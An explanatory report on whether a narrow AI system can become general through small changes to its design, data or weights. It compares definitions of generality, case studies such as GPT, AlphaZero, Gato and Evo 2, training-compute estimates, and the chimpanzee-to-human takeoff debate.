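# Can a narrow AI system be turned into a general one by small changes?

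## What narrow, general and restricted mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how many kinds of task they can do. A chess program can only play chess, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT can write code, analyse images and do many other intellectual tasks, many of which it wasn't specifically trained for. Some proposals for safe AI would have developers build only systems that can do one task or a few. Aguirre (2025) makes a related proposal in *Keep the Future Human*, that governments block AI that is at once highly autonomous, broadly general and superhumanly intelligent, and favour tools that avoid this combination. Critics reply that a developer could turn a limited system into a general one by small changes to its design and training data, so the limits would only delay the danger. The question is whether such a conversion is possible, how it could be done, and what resources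 it would take.

In this report, a *narrow system* is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining or redesign for others. A *general system* performs a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. Aguirre distinguishes the two in nearly the same way. A *restricted design* is any system that its makers have deliberately limited to narrow tasks through its training, the removal of abilities, its interface or its permissions. A restricted design may contain a general system, so it is not necessarily narrow.

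"Small" is harder to define, because a change can be small in one respect and large in another. A programmer can switch a training script to a new dataset in minutes, but the training run that follows may need as much computation as any in the world. Here, a conversion counts as small if it takes a small fraction of the total resources, including code, data, computation and expert labour, needed to build a comparable general system from scratch.

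### How a neural network gets its abilities

Nearly all prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called *weights*. The biggest systems have billions or trillions of them. Engineers first choose an *architecture*, the fixed structure that determines how many layers of calculation the network has, how they connect, and what form the input and output take. At that point the weights are usually random, and the network can't do anything useful.

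Training sets the network's weights using data and an objective, a numerical score (often called the loss) for how well the network does on the data. In Aguirre's example of image recognition, the network receives a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. The score depends on the probability it gave to the correct label. The training procedure calculates which slight adjustments to the weights would have raised that probability, then makes them. After a huge number of repetitions, the network labels pictures well, including pictures that were not in the training data.

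A network's weights store what it has learned. The architecture affects how well and how efficiently it learns, but an architecture alone cannot tell a cat from a dog, and two networks with the same architecture can have quite different abilities if their data or objectives differ. Turning a narrow system into a general one can therefore mean two things, and evidence that one is easy is not evidence about the other. *Converting a design* means reusing the narrow system's code and architecture to train a new, general network from scratch. *Converting a trained system* means changing the narrow system's existing weights until it is general.

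Developers usually train large systems in stages. *Pretraining* comes first and is usually by far the largest stage. For the models behind chatbots, it mainly means predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* is further, usually much smaller, training of a pretrained network, for instance to make its answers more helpful. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations, it takes. In March 2025, Aguirre put the leading general models at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimated that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to match that. Whether a conversion counts as a small change depends largely on whether it needs fine-tuning or a new pretraining run on this scale.

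### Three accounts of generality

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of generality. Goertzel, whose 2005 book helped bring the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) into use, concedes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the term has no broadly accepted precise definition. Several proposed definitions are precise enough to use, but they measure quite different things.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, count performance, over as many environments as possible. They picture an agent that sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a numerical reward. Their measure is:

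Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that sets how likely each observation and reward is, given the same history. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The weighted sum of the expected rewards across all environments in E, written Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

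A specialized system scores low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high V in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue's V is low in all other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times in ten it picks the action that looks best from the table, and otherwise it acts at random. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had substantially reworked it.

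The main drawback, as Legg and Hutter note, is that no program can compute K exactly, so anyone applying the measure has to approximate it. They justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and argue that any weighting of goals and environments into a single scale would be arbitrary. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, skill at running a company or a laboratory would add almost nothing to Υ, because those tasks would take a long program to describe. Yet such skill is a large part of what people fear from general systems.

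In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill, or how well a system does a task, from the efficiency with which it acquires new skills. He uses "intelligence" only for that efficiency, and thinks adding up performance is the wrong way to measure it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses his idea as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed to acquire it.

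Chollet's reason is that developers can raise a system's score without making it any better at unfamiliar problems, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by supplying more training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores an action for every situation it has encountered and, given a new one, returns the action for the nearest match. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It played a cut-down version with 16 characters instead of the full game's 100-plus, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. When a person plays chess superbly, we can infer general intelligence because the person had to learn chess with a mind not made for it, but we can't infer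 the same of a machine. Someone with general abilities can apply them to chess, Chollet writes, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

Chollet also grades systems by how widely they can generalise. *Local generalisation* is handling new examples of a familiar task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. *Broad generalisation is* handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the designers could not foresee. His example is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme generalisation* is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet wrote that only living things could do this. Adding data to a system capable only of local generalisation makes it more skilled at its task, but it still generalises only locally.

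In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but not that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to accompany his definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This objection applies more to the test than to the distinction between skill and efficiency, which still stands.

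*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates capability from generality. *Capability* is how much a system can do. *Generality* is whether it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. To measure both, the paper plots the system's success rate against task difficulty. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve. Generality is 1/S, where S = √(2M − Ψ²) is the spread and M is the area under the curve after each point is multiplied by its difficulty.

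Suppose two systems are tested on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level, drawn evenly from many fields. System A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, whatever the field. System B solves every task in half the fields and none in the other half. Both score 50 per cent on average and have a capability of 5 (1 × 5 for A, 0.5 × 10 for B). For A, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For B, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2. B is less general because it fails half the tasks at every level, including the easiest.

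The same separation appeared in tests of real people and programs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs on puzzles that ask for the missing letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and failed easy ones of other kinds. Among the people, the more capable tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36), but a maze test with 496 participants showed hardly any link (0.03). In these two tests, more capable people did not tend to be less general, but they were not reliably more general either.

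Two features of the metric limit its use for AI systems. First, the score depends entirely on the set of tasks, so a chess engine tested only on chess positions, sorted by difficulty, could look perfectly general. Second, the formula uses only the success rate at each difficulty, so a system that got half the tasks at each difficulty right by luck would have the same curve and score as System B.

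None of the three measures was designed to show whether someone could convert a narrow system into a general one. The experiments by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues record what people, animals and programs can already do, not what they might learn. Chollet's efficiency measure comes closest, because the effort of converting a system is the effort of acquiring new skills. But it measures how well a system adapts without engineers, whereas engineers work on a conversion throughout. A system that is very poor at adapting by itself can still be easy for a skilled team to rebuild. It therefore helps to distinguish covering many tasks from taking up a new one without human redesign, as Kriuk (2026) does in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*.

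Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance at OpenAI, instead distinguishes systems by how they acquire their abilities. In what he calls the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task, as they did with agents for Go and StarCraft. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses its experience of other tasks to do new ones with little or no task-specific training. His example is GPT-2, an early language model that was trained only to predict the next word and then achieved leading results on many other language tasks. Ngo sees the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. He expects the task-based approach to work well wherever data are plentiful, possibly for most of the work in medicine or law. He expects it to struggle with a job like chief executive, where every decision depends on a wide context and there are far too few examples to train on.

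In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview by Filan, Ngo lists several marks of generality: handling a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thinks they go together. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on rules of thumb stored in its weights. When environments vary, data are scarce or the task is long, those rules are not enough, and the system needs some way to do more with limited information.

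### Hard cases

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that generality comes in degrees along many dimensions, with no definite threshold. They still call chess programs and self-driving cars narrow by almost any plausible standard. A self-driving car, for example, cannot offer a legal move when its camera is shown a chessboard. Systems nearer the middle are harder to classify.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi to a superhuman standard by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same design for all three games but trained a separate network for each. By the definitions used here, each trained network is narrow, though the method for making them is fairly flexible. Chollet noted in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games, but Aguirre lists its successor MuZero, which learns games without being told the rules, as general-purpose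 AI. Ngo observes that counting tasks is also difficult, because AlphaZero practised against itself and then played against humans, who have different styles, and this could be counted as one task or two.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, is a clearer case, and Aguirre classes it as narrow. It works on proteins that were not in its training data, but these are new examples of a task it already does, which Chollet calls local generalisation. AlphaFold also shows that a narrow system can be capable and important. Its results matter a great deal to biology, even though it would score close to zero on Legg and Hutter's sum.

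Some people have called language models narrow because their pretraining has a single objective, predicting text. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because the text contains the products of countless different human tasks, and predicting it well takes many of the abilities that produced it. Later training, in which people reward good answers to all sorts of requests, widens the range further. The variety in the training data is therefore a better guide to generality than the number of objectives. Goertzel disagreed that such systems are general, at least about the models of mid-2023. He called them "closed-scope", meaning that they were tied to the range of tasks exemplified on the internet and looked general only because that range is wider than any one person's. His concern was whether they could do what nobody has yet done, which may be a fair test of human-like intelligence. For present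 purposes, though, a system that can do most of what appears on the internet is general.

A retailer might build a customer-service bot by instructing a general language model to discuss only orders and refunds and blocking everything else. To customers, the bot behaves like a narrow system. Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on an agent's inputs and outputs, so the bot would score low on it, while the same model would score much higher if tested directly. Both scores are correct, because the first describes the product and the second describes the model inside it. The bot is a restricted design with a general system inside, and a test run through the customer's chat window could not show how close it is to being general.

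### Four ways to restrict a system

Developers can keep a system to narrow tasks in four ways, and each leaves something different for a would-be converter to do.

Developers can make a system narrow by training it only on narrow data. A network trained only on protein structures has no general ability in its weights to unlock. Anyone who wants a general system has to add that ability, which at worst means paying for a full pretraining run on broad data. It is still unclear how much of that cost the narrow system's code, architecture or weights would save.

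Developers can remove abilities from a general system by further training that suppresses a skill or by deleting parts of the network. Leaving one subject out of an otherwise broad pretraining dataset has a similar result, a general system that lacks ability in one area. The important question is whether the ability is gone or only hidden. The *relearning cost* measures this by comparing the data and computation needed to restore the ability with the amount needed to learn it from scratch. If a brief fine-tuning run restores a skill, most of it was probably still in the weights.

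Developers can limit the interface, as the retailer does with its bot. Software around the model rejects off-topic requests or offers a menu instead of a free text box, and the model's weights don't change. The company that runs the system can make it general by editing or deleting this software, without any training. A customer has to find a prompt that gets past the software, while a thief who copies the weights gets the model without it.

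Or they can limit what the system may do, for example by letting it draft a payment but not send one, or read files but not change them. Aguirre describes a range from passive systems, which supply information for a person to act on, to agents, which act on their own with varying degrees of oversight. Permissions determine where a system falls in that range, so they affect its autonomy more than its generality. Removing them is as easy as removing an interface limit, but it doesn't make the system more competent. Access to a bank account would not make a chess program more general, but it would turn a general model that could previously only give advice into a general agent.

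The critics' claim that restriction only gains time could therefore be true of the retailer's bot but false of the protein predictor. The distinction also matters for laws that treat general-purpose AI as a separate category, since regulators have to decide whether they are classifying the product or the weights inside it. The number of safeguards on a system does not show how hard it would be to make it do other tasks. An operator can remove several layers of interface and permission limits from a general model by changing its settings, while a chess network with no safeguards may need a full pretraining run before it can do anything else.

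## Reusing a narrow system's design with new data

The most direct way to turn a narrow system into a general one is to keep the design, replace the narrow data with broad data, and train again. Engineers have done this, or something close to it, several times in the past decade, and there are records of what they changed and the resources they used. In all the cases below, they reused a design but started each new network from random weights, so these cases don't show how much reusing a narrow network's trained weights would have saved.

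### Five measures of a small change

The claim that the change is small is most plausible when the change is measured in lines of code rewritten. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a teaching version of GPT-2 called nanoGPT. About 300 lines define the network, and about 300 more train it. To train it on Shakespeare's plays instead of web pages, a user runs a short script to prepare the text and specifies a different settings file.

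*New data* is the material the system has to learn from. Engineers count it in tokens, the pieces into which software divides the input. A token is usually a fragment of a word in a language model and a single letter of the genetic code in a DNA model. Both the number of tokens and the difficulty of getting them matter. Anyone can download FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, but there is no comparable collection of robot movements or of decisions by chief executives.

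*Computation* is the number of FLOP in the new training run. *Time* is how long the conversion takes, from the decision to start until the general system works. It depends on computation and the number of chips the developer has, and also on how long it takes to prepare data, recover from failed runs and test the result. Extra chips shorten these steps less than they shorten the training run.

*Expertise* is the skilled labour needed to make the change, including working out which change to make. It is the hardest of the five to measure, and the amount needed falls sharply once someone publishes working code.

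Whether a conversion counts as small also depends on what it is compared with. If it uses as much computation as building a general system from scratch, it isn't small by the definition used here, however short the edit. It may still use little computation compared with what the developer has already used on the narrow system. The first comparison shows how much computation the narrow design saves, while the second shows which developers could carry out the conversion.

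### From translation to GPT

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, and built it to translate text. Its central operation, attention, calculates for each token how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The original network had an encoder, which processed the sentence in one language, and a decoder, which produced the translation one token at a time using the encoder's output. The researchers trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and, separately, on 36 million English and French pairs. The largest version had 213 million parameters, or individual weights. It trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the researchers' estimate.

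For its first GPT model, in 2018, OpenAI dropped the encoder and trained the decoder to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. That model still needed separate fine-tuning for each task. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI moved a step that keeps the network's internal values in a workable range, doubled the amount of text the network could take in at once, and trained it on 8 million web pages. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI limited the attention in some layers to nearby tokens and increased the network to 175 billion parameters and the training text to 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training.

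Very little of the design changed in those three years. The objective was also similar, since the translation decoder already predicted the next token of a translation. But the training computation rose about 14,000-fold, to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the data changed from sentences paired with their translations to ordinary text, which is much more plentiful.

This line led to ChatGPT in 2022 and to the general models in use today, which makes it the best case for the critics. The translator was narrow because its training data were narrow. Nothing in its architecture was specific to translation, and the 2017 paper already included a version that worked out the grammatical structure of English sentences. If a narrow system uses a general-purpose architecture like this one, its code does not prevent it from being turned into a general system.

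But people remember the Transformer because it worked, which is a selection effect. Most of the architectures researchers used for translation before 2017 led to nothing comparable. Nobody could have known from the translation results alone that this architecture would keep improving through a 14,000-fold increase in computation. OpenAI found out by training a series of increasingly large models. Because its findings are public, someone converting a narrow system today can skip that search.

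### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, had a great deal of knowledge about Go built into it. Its engineers trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves, and another to estimate who was winning. They gave the networks hand-designed features, such as how many empty points adjoined each group of stones. They also added a fast, simple move-picker that played positions out to the end.

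Over the next three years DeepMind removed these parts. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned entirely from games against itself, took little more than the positions of the stones as input, and used one network for both jobs. After three days of training it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. It still relied on a Go position being equivalent to its rotations and reflections. Later that year, AlphaZero dropped this shortcut, which fails in chess because pawns move in only one direction. It also allowed for draws. MuZero (2019) looked ahead using a model it learned for each game instead of the rules. The model predicted only what matters for planning, such as the reward and the most promising moves. Because it didn't need the rules to plan, MuZero could also learn 57 Atari video games.

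The method became more general at each step, but each game still needed its own trained network. For AlphaZero, engineers also wrote a new encoding of the board and moves for each game. Retraining also took a lot of computing power. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate practice games, for nine hours in chess, twelve hours in shogi and thirteen days in Go.

The systems in the AlphaGo line needed almost no new outside data because they generated their own. To do this, they needed an environment that could run millions of games with little computation and score each one. Board games and video games provide such an environment, but no change to a system's code would provide one for running a company.

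Later systems from this line were also specialised. DeepMind applied MuZero to video compression for YouTube, and built AlphaTensor (2022) to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaProof (2024), which proves mathematical statements, combined AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, on general language models, but these models already have broad abilities from pretraining. Removing the game-specific parts gave developers a flexible way to improve systems at tasks with checkable results, but it did not by itself give any network abilities beyond the game it had practised.

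### Gato

DeepMind aimed for breadth more directly with Gato in 2022. Gato was a network of about 1.2 billion parameters that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, exchange text messages and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Its architecture was an ordinary Transformer decoder, and most of the new work was in encoding the data. DeepMind turned words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into one sequence of tokens, and trained the network to predict the text and actions in it.

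Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks it was trained on. For most of the control tasks, the training data were recordings of specialist agents that researchers had already trained, each on a single task. So although the change to the architecture was very small, producing the training data required hundreds of narrow systems. Gato shows that one network can hold many skills. It is much weaker evidence that adding skills one by one produces a system that can take on tasks it wasn't trained for, which is the harder half of the definition of a general system.

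DeepMind reused the design in RoboCat (2023), which controlled several kinds of robot arm. Later general assistants came from the GPT line instead, and developers added images and tools to models that had started with text.

### A DNA model and a language model compared

The genome model Evo 2 is a good test of the critics' claim because it is large, narrow as defined here, and closely related to language models. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it to predict the next nucleotide, or letter, in DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and generate sequences as long as a yeast chromosome. That is broad for biology, but it is still one family of tasks, and Evo 2 was not trained to answer questions in English.

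Evo 2's architecture came from language modelling. In 2023, researchers proposed a design called Hyena as a basis for larger language models. Together AI then released StripedHyena, a language model that mixed Hyena layers with attention, and the first Evo model used the same architecture for DNA. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, StripedHyena 2, with Evo 2 as the main example. Most layers in StripedHyena 2 are convolutions, which combine each position with others through a sliding filter. Some filters cover 7 positions, some 128 and some the whole sequence. A few layers use attention instead.

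Other genome models also reuse existing architectures. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) describes one that uses BERT, which Google developed for text in 2018, and another that uses Mamba, which its inventors tested on text, audio and DNA. The Mamba model has an addition that makes it treat DNA's two strands consistently, which would be useless for English.

Most of this borrowing went from text to DNA, while critics worry about conversion from DNA to text. Evo 2 would need few edits for that conversion. Its training code includes components from GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. The model reads its input as bytes, the units in which computers store text, so its input layer already accepts ordinary letters. In the later part of training, the input includes written labels that name a species and the larger groups it belongs to, such as its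 genus and family, but the objective ignores these labels, so the network never learns to write them. Someone converting the model would remove some settings that make sense only for DNA. One gives repetitive stretches a tenth of the normal weight in the objective, and another replaces half the sequences in some datasets with their counterparts from the opposite strand.

Knowing which settings to change is harder. Ku and colleagues trained several versions with 7 billion parameters on 400 billion nucleotides and compared their *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options left after the network's prediction. Guessing evenly among four nucleotides gives a perplexity of 4. The best mixture of convolutions scored 2.83. A version with attention alone also learned DNA, but less well, scoring 3.09. Ku and colleagues recommend testing the mixture again for each new task or kind of data,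 so the best layout for DNA may not be the best for English.

A familiar architecture can fail to train on unfamiliar data. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes training Transformers with 1 billion parameters on DNA. The initial learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 3 × 10⁻⁴. The runs consistently broke down at around step 10,000 of a planned 72,926. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value, a change to only one number, but they needed failed runs to discover that it was wrong.

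Brixi and colleagues stress how much research and engineering the full-sized Evo 2 required. They had to divide the network among many chips and keep the parts synchronised, write new algorithms to use the chips efficiently, and try different mixtures of data. They got poor results when they trained on long stretches of raw genomes from plants, animals and other complex organisms, whose DNA lies mostly outside genes. They have since published the training code, the data and the weights, so another team could skip much of this work.

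That leaves the training run itself, whose size a standard rule of thumb gives:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the input, and it covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments.

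Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters. It was trained on 8.7 trillion tokens in its main stage (516,000 steps of 16.8 million tokens each) and another 600 billion in a later stage on longer sequences, for a total of 9.3 trillion. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds this to 9 trillion. The rule gives 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure Brixi and colleagues report. For GPT-3, using OpenAI's published numbers, it gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table adds two later language models from the comparison by Brixi and colleagues.

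| Model | Data | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Text | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Text | 37 billion in use per token, 671 billion in all | 14.8 trillion | 3.28 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10²⁵ |

Evo 2, a narrow DNA model, took about seven times as much computation to train as GPT-3. It has less than a quarter as many parameters, but it trained on 31 times as many tokens. It took about two-thirds as much computation as DeepSeek V3, a general model that could write essays and computer programs. Anyone who could pay to train Evo 2 could therefore have trained a general language model with a similar amount of computation, given good enough data and skill. The developers of the largest narrow systems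 already have enough computation to train a general system that would have been near the frontier a year or two earlier.

Most narrow systems are much smaller. One DNA model in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* has 1.6 million parameters and was trained only on the human genome, which is 3.2 billion letters long. By the same rule, one pass through the genome takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A training run on the scale of GPT-3's would take about ten million times as much. The code edit might be as short as Evo 2's, but the developer would need far more funding.

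In both cases, a team converting the system would still have to do all the pretraining on text. Evo 2's design might train somewhat faster, since Ku and colleagues measured speeds 1.2 to 2.9 times those of their optimised Transformer at 40 billion parameters. But that speedup comes from a better architecture, and a team that had never built a genome model could get it by downloading the same code.

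### Designs that do not carry over

Some narrow systems have designs that would be of almost no use for a general one. AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version of DeepMind's protein predictor, takes in a protein's sequence along with related sequences from other species, and maintains a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Its layers update the table in triangles of three amino acids, which helps keep the distances among them consistent. A final module places each amino acid in three-dimensional space. Like a language model, AlphaFold 2 uses attention, but a language model has no use for the triangles or the coordinates. AlphaFold 3 (2024) still predicts only molecular structures, but it also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Even that modest extension required DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs to rebuild much of the network and replace the module that produces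 the coordinates.

Chess programs are even further from being general systems. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has included a neural network since 2020, but the network takes the placement of the pieces as input and returns one number, an estimate of who is winning. Hand-written search code uses these estimates to choose moves. Deep Blue combined custom chess chips with an evaluation formula that its engineers largely designed by hand. It had no general training procedure to rerun on other data. Much of the software that plans routes or controls industrial equipment has no learning component.

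A team that tried to convert one of these systems into a general one would replace nearly everything in it. The organisation's staff, chips and experience of large projects might still help, but they aren't part of the system. DeepMind built both AlphaFold and general language models without turning one into the other.

The critics are right about some designs and wrong about others, and even where they are right, reusing the design helps less than it seems to. Code for good general architectures has been public for years, and any developer can start from it. One who already has a genome model still needs nearly as much data and computation as one who has no model. A narrow design therefore does little to stop anyone with those resources from building a general system. But the existence of a narrow system doesn't bring a general one much closer either, unless its weights turn out to be useful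 for building one.

### The argument from chimpanzees and humans

In these cases, no modest redesign made a system general without a large increase in data or computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that human evolution is a case where one did. Humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, and natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in that time. Yet the human brain, which was selected for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, can also design a nuclear power plant, which none of our ancestors had ever needed to do. Yudkowsky infers that small changes to some possible designs enormously widen a system's abilities.

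Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the underlying issue as one of returns on investment in cognition. His summary of that work, *New report*, draws on the growth of our ancestors' brains. A larger brain uses more energy, so selection should favour it only if the benefits outweigh the extra energy use. Yudkowsky takes the continued growth as evidence that each addition was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. He also warns against assuming that two systems have similar abilities because they share many parts. He says AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in computer Go.

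The best-known reply is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or passing on culture, because those abilities had little to do with chimpanzees' survival and reproduction. Simple improvements could therefore go unused for a very long time, and the abilities improved fast once selection began to favour them. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems useful all along. If a simple change would make a system much more general, and generality is useful, they should find the change early, while their systems are still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, without a sudden jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

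In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo finds this reply plausible but far from fully convincing. He gives only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Alternatively, culture may have been of little use to them without other abilities. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about 10 learners on average before someone gets it wrong, compared with about 20 if they copy it correctly 95 per cent of the time. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, even without any change in what evolution was selecting for.

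Ngo is more doubtful that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, and puts the probability at 30 per cent. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on their limits. Developers also don't design the details of a modern network, because training sets the weights, and they understand the result poorly. They often train for what is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. One commenter on Ngo's essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, accepts that simple changes to chimpanzees probably existed, but thinks the real question is whether human designers would miss changes of that kind.

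In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope disputes the premise that a redesign caused the jump. He argues that individual brains improved smoothly as they grew and became more efficient, and that the sudden change came when culture allowed people to build on what earlier generations had learned. If Pope is right, the human case closely resembles the GPT case. The design changed modestly, the brain grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the knowledge available to each learner increased enormously. Language models already train on much of that knowledge, so gaining access to it can't produce the same jump again.

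On any of these accounts, the human case is a small change by only one of the five measures. The genetic difference is slight, but evolution took millions of years and vast numbers of lives to find it. The comparison shows at most that such changes exist, not how hard it would be for an engineer to find one.

Christiano's reply applies less well to restricted designs, because it assumes that developers are trying to make their systems as useful as possible. A developer who deliberately keeps a system narrow is closer to evolution's position with the chimpanzee, and could leave a simple route to generality unused for years. If everyone built only narrow systems, these unused routes might accumulate. But many other developers are now pursuing generality as hard as they can and publishing some of what they find. Someone converting a narrow system is therefore more likely to copy a known route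 than to discover a new one, and the known routes all include a very large training run.

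## What a trained narrow system contributes to a general one

Training on DNA or chess might leave a network with skills that also help it learn English. If so, a developer who starts from the narrow system's weights will need less text than one who starts from random weights. The *saving* is the fraction of the data or computation that the narrow start makes unnecessary for the same performance:

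saving = 1 − (amount needed from the narrow start ÷ amount needed from a random start)

If a network needs 100 billion tokens of text to become general when it starts from random weights, and 70 billion when it starts from a narrow system's weights, the saving is 30 per cent. This figure leaves out the narrow system's own training, which is already done when someone converts an existing system. The saving is negative if the narrow training makes the network need more text than it would from random weights.

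Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the saving for a large narrow system. The closest evidence comes from researchers who want to train language models on less text. They train a network briefly on artificial sequences that contain no language, then train it on ordinary text, and compare it with a network that skipped the first step, which they call *pre-pretraining*.

### Brackets, sorting and cellular automata

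In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages for the first phase of training. They expected a network to benefit most from languages that have nested structure, as sentences do, and that a Transformer can learn well enough to handle longer strings than it trained on. They compared four: one type of bracket, as in ((())); many types that must nest properly, as in ([{}]); many types whose pairs may cross, as in ([{])}; and plain repetition, as in 123123. In a model with 160 million parameters, the crossing brackets helped most, and repetition didn't help however long the model trained on it. Random strings did harm, so the benefit depends on what the first phase contains.

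Hu and colleagues then tried the crossing brackets on a model with a billion parameters. With 1.10 billion tokens, including about 30 million tokens of brackets, it matched a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone, which is 33 per cent fewer tokens. They also tested whether the smaller model still used what it had learned from brackets. They picked out the half of its attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, the model did much better with only those heads switched on than with a random half, so some of the early learning had survived.

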